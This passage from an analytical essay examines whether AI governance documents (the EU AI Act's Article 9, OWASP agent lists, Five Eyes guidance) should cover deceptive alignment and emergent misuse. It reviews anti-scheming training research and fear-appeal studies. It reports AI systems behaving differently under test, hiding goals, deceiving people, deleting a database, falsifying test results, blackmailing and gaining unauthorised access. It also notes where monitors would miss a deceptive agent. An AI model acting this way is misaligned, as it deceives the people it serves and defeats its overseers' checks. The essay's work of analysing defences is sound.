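The two readings differ when a hazard comes from the provider's own product and nobody has a good way to reduce it. Such a hazard is left out under the exclusion reading, but it remains the provider's responsibility under the allocation reading because nobody else is better placed to deal with it.

The exclusion reading fits the wording of Article 9(3) better. If lawmakers had wanted only to assign responsibility, they could have limited Article 9 to risks that arise from a system's development or design. Instead, they limited it to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. The limit is weak, though, because providing adequate technical information counts as a way to reduce a risk.

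### Whether disclosure brings a risk back in

A provider can satisfy paragraph 3 by reducing a risk through "adequate technical information" alone. If the provider warns an employer about a hazard and the employer takes a precaution as a result, the warning has reduced the risk. Article 9 then covers the hazard even if the provider can't change the system. On this argument, the exclusion applies only to hazards where a warning would be of no use to anyone.

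The first of two objections is that "reasonably mitigated" must mean more than "mentioned", or paragraph 3 would exclude nothing. That is right, but it only rules out warnings too vague to reduce risk, such as a notice that results may vary. Advice to recheck a particular kind of decision can reduce risk.

The other objection concerns deployers whose only precaution is not to use the system. If a warning leads an employer to keep human recruiters, it has mitigated the risk under the broad definition that Saeri and colleagues use. Under NIST's narrower definition, the employer has avoided the risk rather than mitigated it, and the provider could argue that paragraph 3 excludes that risk. That would be a strange result, since the employer would lose the warning when it most needed one.

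Providers can't substitute disclosure for safe design, even though disclosure can bring a hazard back into scope. Paragraph 5 still requires them to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and it lists measures in much the same order as the machinery standard.

Even a provider that adopts the exclusion reading has to know about a hazard before it can decide that the hazard is excluded. But Article 9 doesn't explicitly require the provider to record that decision, so employers might never learn of it.

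### A hiring system that may act differently under test

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, built on a language model that another firm trained. Before launch, the company tests the system on 4,000 invented applications, and the system shortlists 30% of both the men and the women. In real use, it shortlists 30% of the men but only 24% of the women. The results differ because the model detected that the tidy, invented applications were a fairness test and ranked them differently.

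Article 9 relies heavily on testing, which can miss this hazard. Providers must test a system against metrics and thresholds set in advance before they put it on the market, and the hiring system passed its tests.

The provider could foresee the risk, since researchers have measured differences between test and real behaviour in several models. In the comparison by Hsu and Arnesen the models behaved worse in tests, but a provider can't assume its own model will do the same. The provider could also reduce the risk by testing on real past applications, removing names and other clues to an applicant's sex, and tracking shortlisting rates after launch. It could tell employers that the test results may not carry over, and advise them to have a recruiter read a random sample of the rejected applications. None of these measures is a fix, but together they should catch a gap of six percentage points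 fairly quickly. Article 9 therefore covers the hazard on either reading.

Deceptive alignment is a harder case. The company didn't train the model and can't inspect its goals.

| Question | The model acts differently under test | The model hides goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk known or reasonably foreseeable? | Yes | Arguable, since nobody can say how likely it is in this model |
| Can the provider reduce it through design? | Partly | Only by limiting what the model can do |
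| Can information reduce it? | Yes, because employers can check rejections | Yes, because the same checks limit the harm |
| Covered on the exclusion reading? | Yes | Yes, if it is foreseeable |
| Covered on the allocation reading? | Yes | Yes, if it is foreseeable, though the model's developer shares the work |

Article 9 lets a provider leave out a hazard if there is too little evidence for it or if nobody can reduce it. A provider that wanted to leave out deceptive alignment would have a stronger case on the first ground, by arguing that the hazard isn't "reasonably foreseeable".

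### OWASP's entries on deceptive and rogue agents

OWASP has listed deceptive behaviour in two documents on agents, although the evidence is thin and there is no fix. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide for people who build and defend agents, covers 17 threats. One is "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", in which an agent takes harmful or forbidden actions to reach its goal although no attacker has told it to. In one example, an agent traded shares on inside information. In another, an agent pretended to have impaired vision so that a person it hired would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. OWASP acknowledges that the threat is "at an early stage".

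Later in the same guide, OWASP instead describes the threat as one that attackers cause by exploiting prompt injection or an agent's tendency to get around constraints. The plan that follows covers three threats together, and the first part of its goal is to stop attackers from manipulating the agent's intentions. One measure is to track how often an agent asks to change its goals, because a spike could reveal that someone is trying to redirect it. But a deceptively aligned model already has its own goals and no reason to ask for new ones, so the count would stay at zero.

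The second document, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025), lists "Rogue Agents" tenth. It introduces the entry as a response to agents that had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Its example is a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure.

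Sources define "rogue" agents differently. Velida, in *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, quotes a definition that includes "model issues" and notes that an agent can go rogue without being attacked. *Rogue agents*, a lesson for developers from the security company Snyk, defines them as "malicious or compromised" and focuses on what happens after an agent's behaviour starts to drift. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes agents that game their targets, such as one that deletes a company's backups because that is the most effective way to cut costs.

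Whether an agent was deceptive from the start or corrupted later affects which defences work. Many monitoring tools look for departures from an agent's normal behaviour, so they might catch an agent that drifts after reading a poisoned document. They could miss one that was deceptive from its first day, because it would have no earlier honest behaviour to compare against and would behave well while waiting for an opportunity.

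### Which of the measures work

Some measures in OWASP's two entries reduce the hazard by making builders less likely to deploy a deceptive model. Others only limit the damage, and a few are measures in name only. The table sorts them by what they would do about a deceptively aligned model.

| Measure | Likely effect | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse harmful tasks | Helps if the lesson carries over, but a deceptive model might refuse only while observed | Reduces the hazard for model developers; nominal for builders who can't train the model |
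| Attack the model in tests and check that its behaviour is consistent | Can expose deception if the model can't tell the tests from real use | Reduces the hazard |
| Check the agent's statements with another model | Catches claims that records contradict, but not hidden goals | Limits damage |
| Restrict the agent's tools and isolate it | Caps the harm whatever the model's motives | Limits damage |
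| Require a person to approve high-risk actions | Works if the person checks more than the agent's own account | Limits damage |
| Keep logs that nobody can alter, and monitor them | Shortens the time before someone notices | Limits damage |
| Use "watchdog" agents to check on other agents | May notice sooner than a person, unless the watchdog fails in the same way | Limits damage |
| Install a kill switch | Stops further harm once someone has noticed | Limits damage |
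| Track requests to change goals | None | Nominal |

Most of the measures that work limit damage, and an application builder can use nearly all of them. The two that reduce the hazard itself depend on a model behaving in training or tests as it would in real use, which is in doubt.

Velida's own project, a small agent that answers questions about Velida's health data, shows what a builder gains from the entry. Its 12 tools can only read data, so a rogue agent could not change or delete the health records. It could still give misleading advice about sleep or diet, because restricting an agent's tools doesn't limit what it tells people. Velida can cut off the agent's access within seconds, but someone has to notice a problem first, and the project has no automatic alerts.

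Snyk states the limits of its recommendations, which helps readers judge how much to rely on each one. It suggests giving each agent a machine-readable statement of what the agent should be doing and having the surrounding software block anything else, but says this is emerging practice and not yet a mature standard. It also warns that watchdog agents can drift, and advises making them simpler than the agents they watch and allowing them only to raise alerts.

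### Where nominal mitigations come from

The layout of a document can encourage mitigations in name only. The main table in OWASP's guide has a column for mitigations, and OWASP filled it in for all 17 threats. A writer who has to fill in that column will usually find something to put there, even for a hazard that nobody knows how to prevent. OWASP acknowledges one gap in its entry on rogue agents in multi-agent systems, where it notes that cryptographic attestation for language models does "not yet exist". Attestation would provide proof that nobody had tampered with a model. OWASP recommends controlled hosting, regular testing and monitoring instead.

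Nominal mitigations also appear when writers group hazards together. For example, OWASP's plan of action recommends tracking requests to change goals for both hijacking and deceptive behaviour. This is a sensible defence against hijacking, but only a nominal one against deceptive behaviour.

Whether a measure is useful also depends on who is reading the guidance. OpenAI can train a model to refuse harmful tasks, but the refund team can't. If the team's managers ask what it has done about deceptive behaviour, the team may be tempted to answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. That may be true, but the managers still won't know how much risk remains.

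Listing a mitigation in name only can do more harm than leaving the entry blank, which at least prompts the reader to ask what to do. Saeri and colleagues found one framework that lists "implement AI alignment validation system", which suggests that such systems exist and work. A company might buy one and then give its agent more authority than before. MITRE avoids this problem by having a category for techniques with limited or no effective mitigation.

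### The 2026 list for language-model applications

None of the ten headings in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications is about misalignment. This may be because OWASP divides the subject between its lists. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the language-model list covers models used as a component inside an application, while the agent list covers models that can act, with tools and a memory. Rogue agents are in the agent list, which makes sense because a model that only drafts text has fewer ways to pursue a hidden goal. But a builder who reads only the language-model list, which is more famous, will miss them.

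The 2026 edition is also the first in which OWASP checked its experts' opinions against incidents. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but on the incident data alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks appear in incident databases. If so, a list based only on recorded harm would have dropped prompt injection because people were managing it well, even though it has no fix. Readers might then have relaxed the defences that kept recorded incidents low.

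The explanation is plausible, but the figures would look the same if practitioners had overestimated the risk. Vulnerability databases may also miss many attacks, since a company that loses money to an injected instruction has little reason to report it. By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data.

"Excessive agency", which covers the harm a model can do when it has too much power, rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises builders to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around it. A team that followed this advice would limit the damage from a deceptive model even if it didn't know that models could be deceptive. But it might relax those controls after the model had behaved well for months.

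### Advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand go further in their joint guidance on agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. They also suggest stopping low-value work instead of automating it.

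In explaining this advice, the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", including hiding their true abilities and intentions. They also say that methods for evaluating agents are immature, and that the gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until the methods improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

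This guidance shows that readers can act on a hazard even when it has no fix. The agencies have no fix for deceptive behaviour, so they advise people to limit what they use AI agents for. Any builder can follow that advice without understanding how the model works.

What counts as low-risk is less clear. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easily someone could reverse them, but they don't set a cut-off. The refund agent is a borderline case. A single $50 refund is a small loss, but the agent reads customers' personal details and the team may not be able to recover the money. In one of the agencies' cautionary examples, an attacker uses an agent for customer-support tickets to reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. A cautious team would probably have the agent draft refunds and leave the payments to people. The hiring system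 would clearly not count as low-risk if it worked as an agent, although the EU's Act will allow companies to sell such systems if they meet its requirements.

Organisations may also ignore such a strict rule, and the agencies seem to expect that some will. They recommend that several agents and a person approve "high-stakes actions", which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would have little reason to attempt.

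Their advice on expanding an agent's role is more troubling. They suggest starting with limited access and increasing it in steps, using continuous evaluation to decide when to make each increase. This is sound for ordinary mistakes, which tend to show up early. But it is hard to reconcile with the warning about behaviour under evaluation, for the same reason that 10,000 correct refunds are weak grounds for a $5,000 cap. A safer rule would base each new limit on how large a loss the organisation could withstand.

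The many measures in the guidance also vary in how well they address deceptive alignment. The agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. That can help against tampering, but it would give little real protection against deceptive alignment. A model with hidden goals would still pass if it was the one its developer had supplied. Other measures suit the hazard better, such as varying the timing and conditions of evaluations, flagging cases where an agent's actions don't match its stated intentions, and keeping agents from writing to their own logs.

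### What large counts of documents can show

A handful of documents can't show how common an omission is. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a much larger review, carried out with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers classified over 1,000 documents from AGORA, a collection of laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents from the United States and elsewhere. They recorded the risks each document covers, the people and industries it applies to, and the stage of an AI system's life it addresses, among other features. The announcement gives no figure for how many documents cover misalignment.

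Such a count of mentions would be useful, but it can be too low for broad laws and too high for detailed guides. Article 9 doesn't name misalignment or any other technical hazard, yet it may require the provider of a hiring system to deal with one. A researcher who searched for "misalignment" would record a gap that may not exist. The researcher would also count OWASP's guide as covering the subject, although some of its measures are nominal.

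The figure also couldn't explain the omissions in the other documents. To explain them, the researchers would have to compare hazards backed by equally good evidence. Laws complicate that comparison, because a law on political deepfakes has no reason to mention misalignment, whatever its drafters thought of the evidence or the available fixes.

The survey of mitigations by Saeri and colleagues is even less useful for detecting an actionability filter. Its 831 entries come from 13 frameworks that were usable only because they listed mitigations. Suppose one framework's writers considered ten hazards, had one measure for each of eight, and dropped the other two. Another framework's writers thought of only eight hazards and had one measure for each. Both frameworks would add eight mitigations to the survey, and the data would not show that the first group had dropped two hazards.

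The total of 831 also gives nominal mitigations the same weight as effective ones. An instruction to validate a model's alignment counts once, as does a spending cap. The survey set out to collect what people have proposed, and it is a good source for a builder who wants to know that. But the count doesn't show how many of the proposals reduce risk, or which hazards still have no mitigation that does.

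The way writers organise a framework can also affect what they leave out. A framework organised around countermeasures has no place for a hazard that has none, but writers who organise by risk could list the hazard and admit that they have no answer to it.

Drafts would be better evidence than finished documents, because they can include hazards that were later removed. The drafts of the AI Act show who proposed the limit in Article 9 and how its scope changed. OWASP published an early draft of its agent list and received thousands of comments on it, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. A researcher could compare that draft with the final list to find which hazards were dropped, then check the comments for objections that those hazards had no fix.

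## What can be done about deceptive alignment and emergent misuse

An editor who omits a hazard because readers can do nothing about it is making a factual claim, and there is now a fair amount of evidence to test it. Developers have trained models to deceive much less in tests, though no developer has shown that a model is free of hidden goals. Most of the useful measures against emergent misuse come after release, once someone has noticed the problem.

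### Training models against deception

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which describes an attempt to train deceptive behaviour out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers wrote rules against covert action and trained the models to reason about the rules before acting. They then measured how often the models acted covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, in 26 tests that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

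Some of this improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. After the training, they more often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers also found that a model acted covertly less often when they made it more aware of the test, and more often when they made it less aware.

If o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and otherwise behaved as badly as before the training, it would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests for its rate of covert behaviour to fall from 13% to 0.4%. That seems unlikely, so the training probably did reduce covert behaviour. But if o3 recognised 90% of the tests, its rate in the rest could have been 4%, ten times the published figure. The training might also have taught the model to hide its deception better, and a low score can't rule that out.

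Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misalignment on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same case, attributes this to the model realising it was being tested. As part of their audit before release, Anthropic researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less aware of the tests. Only someone with access to a model's internals can do this, so the refund team would have to rely on the developer.

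### Teaching a model the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train Anthropic's models to behave well. The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could get what it wanted by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
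|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 3% |
| About three times as much of the same material | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The 10,000 examples in the second row all showed the right behaviour, but they cut misbehaviour by only about a third. Examples that also explained the behaviour worked much better. The advice examples matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. They were also the least like the tests, because in them the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

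The advice examples also improved the model's results in a separate, broader audit. Training on close copies of the tests lowered the model's misalignment scores on those tests but didn't improve its audit results similarly. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on such copies, which may be another reason it did so well on the tests. In unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

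In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through later rounds of training.

All of this is good evidence that developers can make harmful behaviour less common, but weaker evidence about deceptive alignment. Anthropic built the models before publishing the test scenarios, so the models couldn't have read about them, but they could still have noticed that a situation was contrived. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Better values should make hidden goals less likely, but nobody can measure by how much.

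### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training carried over and some did not. It suggests that developers can't assume a promising method will work in situations where they haven't tested it.

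The same examples of good behaviour in training are compatible with more than one set of values, so a developer can't infer a model's values from those examples alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's.

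Progress may be fast on problems that researchers can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the gains held on a new benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

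However, Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public benchmarks. A typical benchmark for deception checks whether a model under pressure produces statements that contradict its beliefs. No comparable benchmark exists for a goal that a model never reveals, so the agents would have had no score to improve. This fits the argument that a hazard may lack a fix because nobody can measure it.

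Serious misbehaviour has also continued outside tests. Anthropic has investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Lindsey mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents don't prove that any model was deceptively aligned, but they show that training hasn't eliminated the behaviour people worry about. Lindsey also expects developers to catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

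Even people who think today's models are mostly safe may doubt that this will last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), evhub judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### What a reminder in the prompt can do

An application builder usually can't retrain the model, so the easiest measure is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such instructions work. They gave agents built on 11 models a memory of past interactions, including the feedback each interaction had received, then set them a new task. Many agents copied behaviour that had earned good feedback, such as offering refunds that nobody had authorised. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a safety reminder in the prompt.

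These are the average rates of unsafe responses across the 11 models:

| Type of work | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The reminder helped on average, but it barely made a difference in customer service. Leaving out the memory worked far better, so the refund team could stop its agent from learning from past cases, or have a person choose which cases it keeps. In sales, the reminder eliminated unsafe responses from two models, but two others got worse. There were only 40 cases in all, so the figures for a single model are rough.

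Reminders worked better against a more obvious danger. Liu and colleagues had agents look for software online and planted malicious code in what they found. Gemini 3 Pro went ahead in 95% of cases without a warning to treat outside code as unsafe, and in 3% with one. Seed-OSS-36B still went ahead in 89% of cases with the warning. A builder would have to test a reminder on its own model before relying on it.

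None of these experiments tested whether a reminder works against hidden goals. A deceptively aligned model might follow the reminder only while observed, so a reminder is close to being a mitigation in name only for that hazard.

Builders who do retrain models can also make them less honest by accident. Liu and colleagues mixed incorrect medical answers into otherwise clean training data. Even when only 1% of the data was bad, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in one model and 24 in another. Training on conversations that biased users had rated highly also made models more dishonest. If the refund team ever trains its own model, it should check the data carefully and avoid using customer satisfaction as the only measure of a good answer.

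### Why tests before release can't list every misuse

People can only test for misuses they have thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains why anticipating them is difficult. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other systems it works with. Its developer finishes testing before most of those combinations exist. Later users may also have better tools or more computing power than the testers did.

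Databases of past incidents help only partly. Most reports are voluntary, so the databases contain the incidents that attracted attention, which aren't necessarily the most likely or most harmful ones. They also won't contain new kinds of misuse.

Builders can still find more misuses than they would by testing only what they expect customers to do. Engineers in other industries use structured brainstorming, in which a group goes through a system and asks "what if" about each part. The refund team might ask what would happen if a customer wanted information about someone else. The team could then discover that the agent gives out the names of employees who handled earlier cases, before anyone uses it to harass those employees. But the team would never know whether its list of questions was complete.

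### Monitoring and withdrawal

After release, builders can watch for misuse they didn't foresee. Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of information that help: where and how organisations use a model, what people do with each application, and what harm results. Different parties often hold each kind. The refund team can see its customers' conversations, but only OpenAI might notice the same trick in hundreds of other companies' applications. Neither may hear from an employee who is being harassed at home. The problem of linking the three kinds of information is still unsolved, partly because of privacy.

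Monitoring reduces harm only if someone acts on what it reveals. Research that Ziosi and colleagues cite found that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any visible response. The refund team should therefore decide in advance who reads the alerts and who is allowed to switch the agent off.

Withdrawal is the strongest response, and it works well when a model runs on its developer's computers. The developer can block an account, restore an earlier version or shut the model down for everyone. A shutdown also cuts off honest customers, so a company that depends on the model needs another way to do the work. The refund team, for instance, would need enough staff to process refunds by hand.

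A developer that has released a model's weights has given up this option. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy and run it on their own computer. The developer can remove the file from its website, but it can't delete those copies, monitor how people use them or make anyone install a safer version. Users can also undo some of the safety training. According to Ziosi and colleagues, current methods for making a model "unlearn" a harmful ability usually only suppress it, and further training can bring it back.

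The developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before publishing the weights. It can first offer the model only through its own service, study how people misuse it, and then decide whether to release the weights. It can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which seems to work better for complex knowledge, such as parts of science and engineering, than for simple tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Neither measure will prevent misuse that nobody discovers until after the release.

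### The European ban on "nudification" apps

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn photos of clothed people into fake nude images. The European Union has banned them through the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply in December 2026.

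Guidance for builders could have done little about these apps, because the builders were offering the harmful service. A better-trained model could not have solved the problem either, since people can keep using older models whose weights are already public. A law can give companies a reason to stop offering such apps even though the technology remains available.

The EU's ban on nudification apps won't remove copies of the models from private computers, and people outside the EU may continue to offer the service. The ban took effect on 2 December, so nobody can yet tell how much harm it will prevent. A similar ban would be hard to justify for most misuse. Europeans lose very little when nudification apps are banned, but banning every model that someone could use for harassment would eliminate many useful products.

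Legislators could write this ban only because they could name the misuse. For misuse that nobody has identified yet, a more useful law would require companies to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Such duties exist mostly in the EU so far, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that regulators could receive more reports than they can handle.

### What each party can do

| | Deceptive alignment | Emergent misuse |
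|---|---|---|
| **Application builder** | Cap what the agent can do, and keep the caps after a clean record. Ask the developer how test awareness affected its results. Choose another model, or none. | Ask "what if" questions before launch. Keep logs and a reporting channel. Switch off the feature that people misuse and tell the developer. |
| **Model developer** | Train on reasons as well as examples. Repeat tests with the model's awareness of them reduced. Delay release, including use inside the company, if the results are unclear. | Look for patterns across customers. Block accounts or withdraw the model. Study misuse of a hosted version before releasing weights. |
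| **Regulator** | Require developers to publish test results and give independent assessors enough access. Set rules for use inside the company. | Ban products whose harm clearly outweighs their value. Require monitoring and incident reports, and act on them. |

Ziosi and colleagues name the parties they consider best placed to solve each open problem. For steering a model towards safe behaviour, they name developers' research teams and outside researchers, but not application builders or regulators. For keeping safeguards suited to how people really use a system, they add the companies that deploy it. They name regulators for problems where developers have little incentive to act alone, such as independent assessment and monitoring after release.

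This division supports a narrower case for leaving deceptive alignment out of a builder's checklist. But Ziosi and colleagues were assigning research problems, not everyday precautions such as spending caps, so their list doesn't imply that application builders have nothing to do.

Some precautions also take surprisingly little effort. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Companies often choose their own names for their assistants. The refund team uses a different developer's model and may not see the same effect, but it can run its tests under the name customers will see.

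### For whom "no known mitigation" is true

Application builders, model developers and regulators can all do something about deceptive alignment. Application builders can limit the damage, and developers have training methods that probably make it less likely, though by an unknown amount. Regulators can make developers disclose what they know. None of them has a fix, so an editor could accurately write "no known fix" for all three.

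Whether emergent misuse can be fixed depends more on timing, because builders may be able to fix a particular misuse completely once they know about it. For example, the refund team could remove employees' names from the records its agent can read, so the agent would have no names to reveal.

A hazard comes close to having no fix once a developer has released the model's weights, because the developer can then do little more than warn people and publish a safer version. People who have never used the model may have even fewer options. Someone whose photo is online can't stop a stranger from running it through a nudification model, and would have to rely on websites to remove the resulting image and on the authorities to enforce the law.

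## Whether warnings without a remedy make people give up

An accurate entry on a hazard that has no fix could still do harm. The refund team might read that nobody can rule out deceptive alignment, conclude that precautions are pointless, and drop the spending caps that would limit the damage. Or it might dismiss the idea as science fiction. If most builders reacted in one of these ways, an editor would have a good reason to leave such entries out.

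Public health researchers have argued about a similar question for decades. Health campaigns often use "fear appeals", messages that warn people of the harm they will suffer if they don't take a recommended action. Some campaigners are confident that these messages work, while others think they backfire, especially among people who doubt they can protect themselves.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

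Kim Witte, a communication researcher, tried to explain why some fear appeals fail in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). According to her "extended parallel process model", people who receive a warning make up to two judgements:

1. **The threat.** They consider how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message and go no further.
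2. **The response.** If the threat frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action works, which Witte calls response efficacy, and whether they are able to carry it out, which she calls self-efficacy.

People who think that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. People who doubt either point try to control their fear instead. They may deny the danger, avoid thinking about it, or dismiss the message as an attempt to manipulate them. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, concludes that a fear appeal can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

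Suppose OpenAI's checklist warned the refund team that its model might be hiding goals of its own, but gave no advice. If the team found the warning credible and could think of nothing to do about it, Witte would expect the team to point to its 10,000 correct refunds, skip the entry, or accuse the writers of scaremongering.

None of these reactions is quite fatalism. A fatalist believes that the danger is real and that nothing will change the outcome, while someone in denial believes the danger is small. Both do nothing, so researchers can't tell them apart if they record only whether people acted.

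The theory also allows for a better reaction. When a message gives no information about whether a response works, people rely on their experience and earlier beliefs. An engineer who reads a warning about hidden goals that offers no remedy may think of a spending cap on their own. Leaving out a remedy could therefore have a different effect from stating that none exists.

### What the meta-analyses found

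Witte tested her own theory with Mike Allen in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which combined results from more than 100 articles to estimate average effects. An abridged French version, Allen and Witte's *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (2004), gives the main results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Stronger fear appeals moved people's attitudes (r = 0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15) in the recommended direction. They also produced more denial and other defensive reactions (0.20), and people who reacted defensively were less likely to change (−0.18). As Witte had predicted, people became more defensive when a message did less to convince them that they could protect themselves. But that correlation was only −0.11, so this part of the message explained about 1% of the variation in defensiveness.

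Witte's theory also predicts that a more frightening message should help only people who think they can respond to the danger, but this prediction did worse. Frightening messages that did little to build this confidence produced the most defensive reactions, yet on average they still persuaded more people to act than milder messages that also did little to build it. Allen and Witte found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy, although they had few studies and could have missed one. They still warned campaigners that messages without effective advice could backfire among people who doubt their own abilities.

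Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, had far more data, with 248 separate samples from 127 articles and 27,372 people in all. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in a group usually differ from one another. They then compared messages that assured people that the recommended action worked, or that they could manage it, with messages that gave neither assurance.

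| Type of message | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an assurance | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |

An effect of 0.21 means that the average person who received the stronger warning responded better than about 58% of the comparison group. With an assurance, this rose to about 67%. Warnings without the assurance therefore had about half the benefit, but they still helped. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances where fear appeals backfire and found none.

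In some individual experiments, however, warnings do seem to have backfired. In a 1990 experiment by Self and Rogers, a warning had an effect of 0.64 when it gave people confidence in the response and −0.55 when it didn't, with 42 people in each comparison. A study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle found an even wider gap, 1.40 against −0.60, with only 22 people in each. Wong and Cappella had over 270 people in each comparison and found effects of 0.81 and −0.01, so the less reassuring warning neither helped nor harmed. A tetanus experiment found almost no difference. Small studies often produce extreme results by chance, which is a reason to trust the average more, but some audiences may really react badly.

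Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated messages that didn't mention whether the recommended response worked from messages that cast doubt on it, such as one telling women that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, fear appeals had more influence when they explained that the response worked. Encouraging people about their own ability made no detectable difference. Casting doubt on the response didn't either, which is surprising because it might be expected to do the most damage.

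This suggests that readers can learn that a measure is imperfect without rejecting the whole warning, which is mildly encouraging for an editor who wants to be honest about weak measures. But failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

Critics of fear appeals interpret the research differently. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, concludes that information about coping promotes protective action more than information about the threat does, and recommends considering other methods. This disagreement is mostly about whether campaigners should frighten people at all. An editor only has to decide whether to include a hazard that is frightening in itself. The editor also has no reason to exaggerate it, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found that very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones in 21 samples that allowed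 the comparison.

A more serious limitation of the meta-analyses is that none of the experiments tested a danger people could do nothing about, because a fear appeal by definition recommends an action. A message might tell smokers to quit without assuring them that quitting works, but most smokers already know that it does. The results therefore apply reasonably well to an entry on prompt injection, which can recommend spending caps, but poorly to an entry that gives no advice.

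Most of the experiments were also short. Researchers measured the result within a day in 194 of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify by timing, but people may take much longer than that to give up.

### Telling people about a disease they could not prevent

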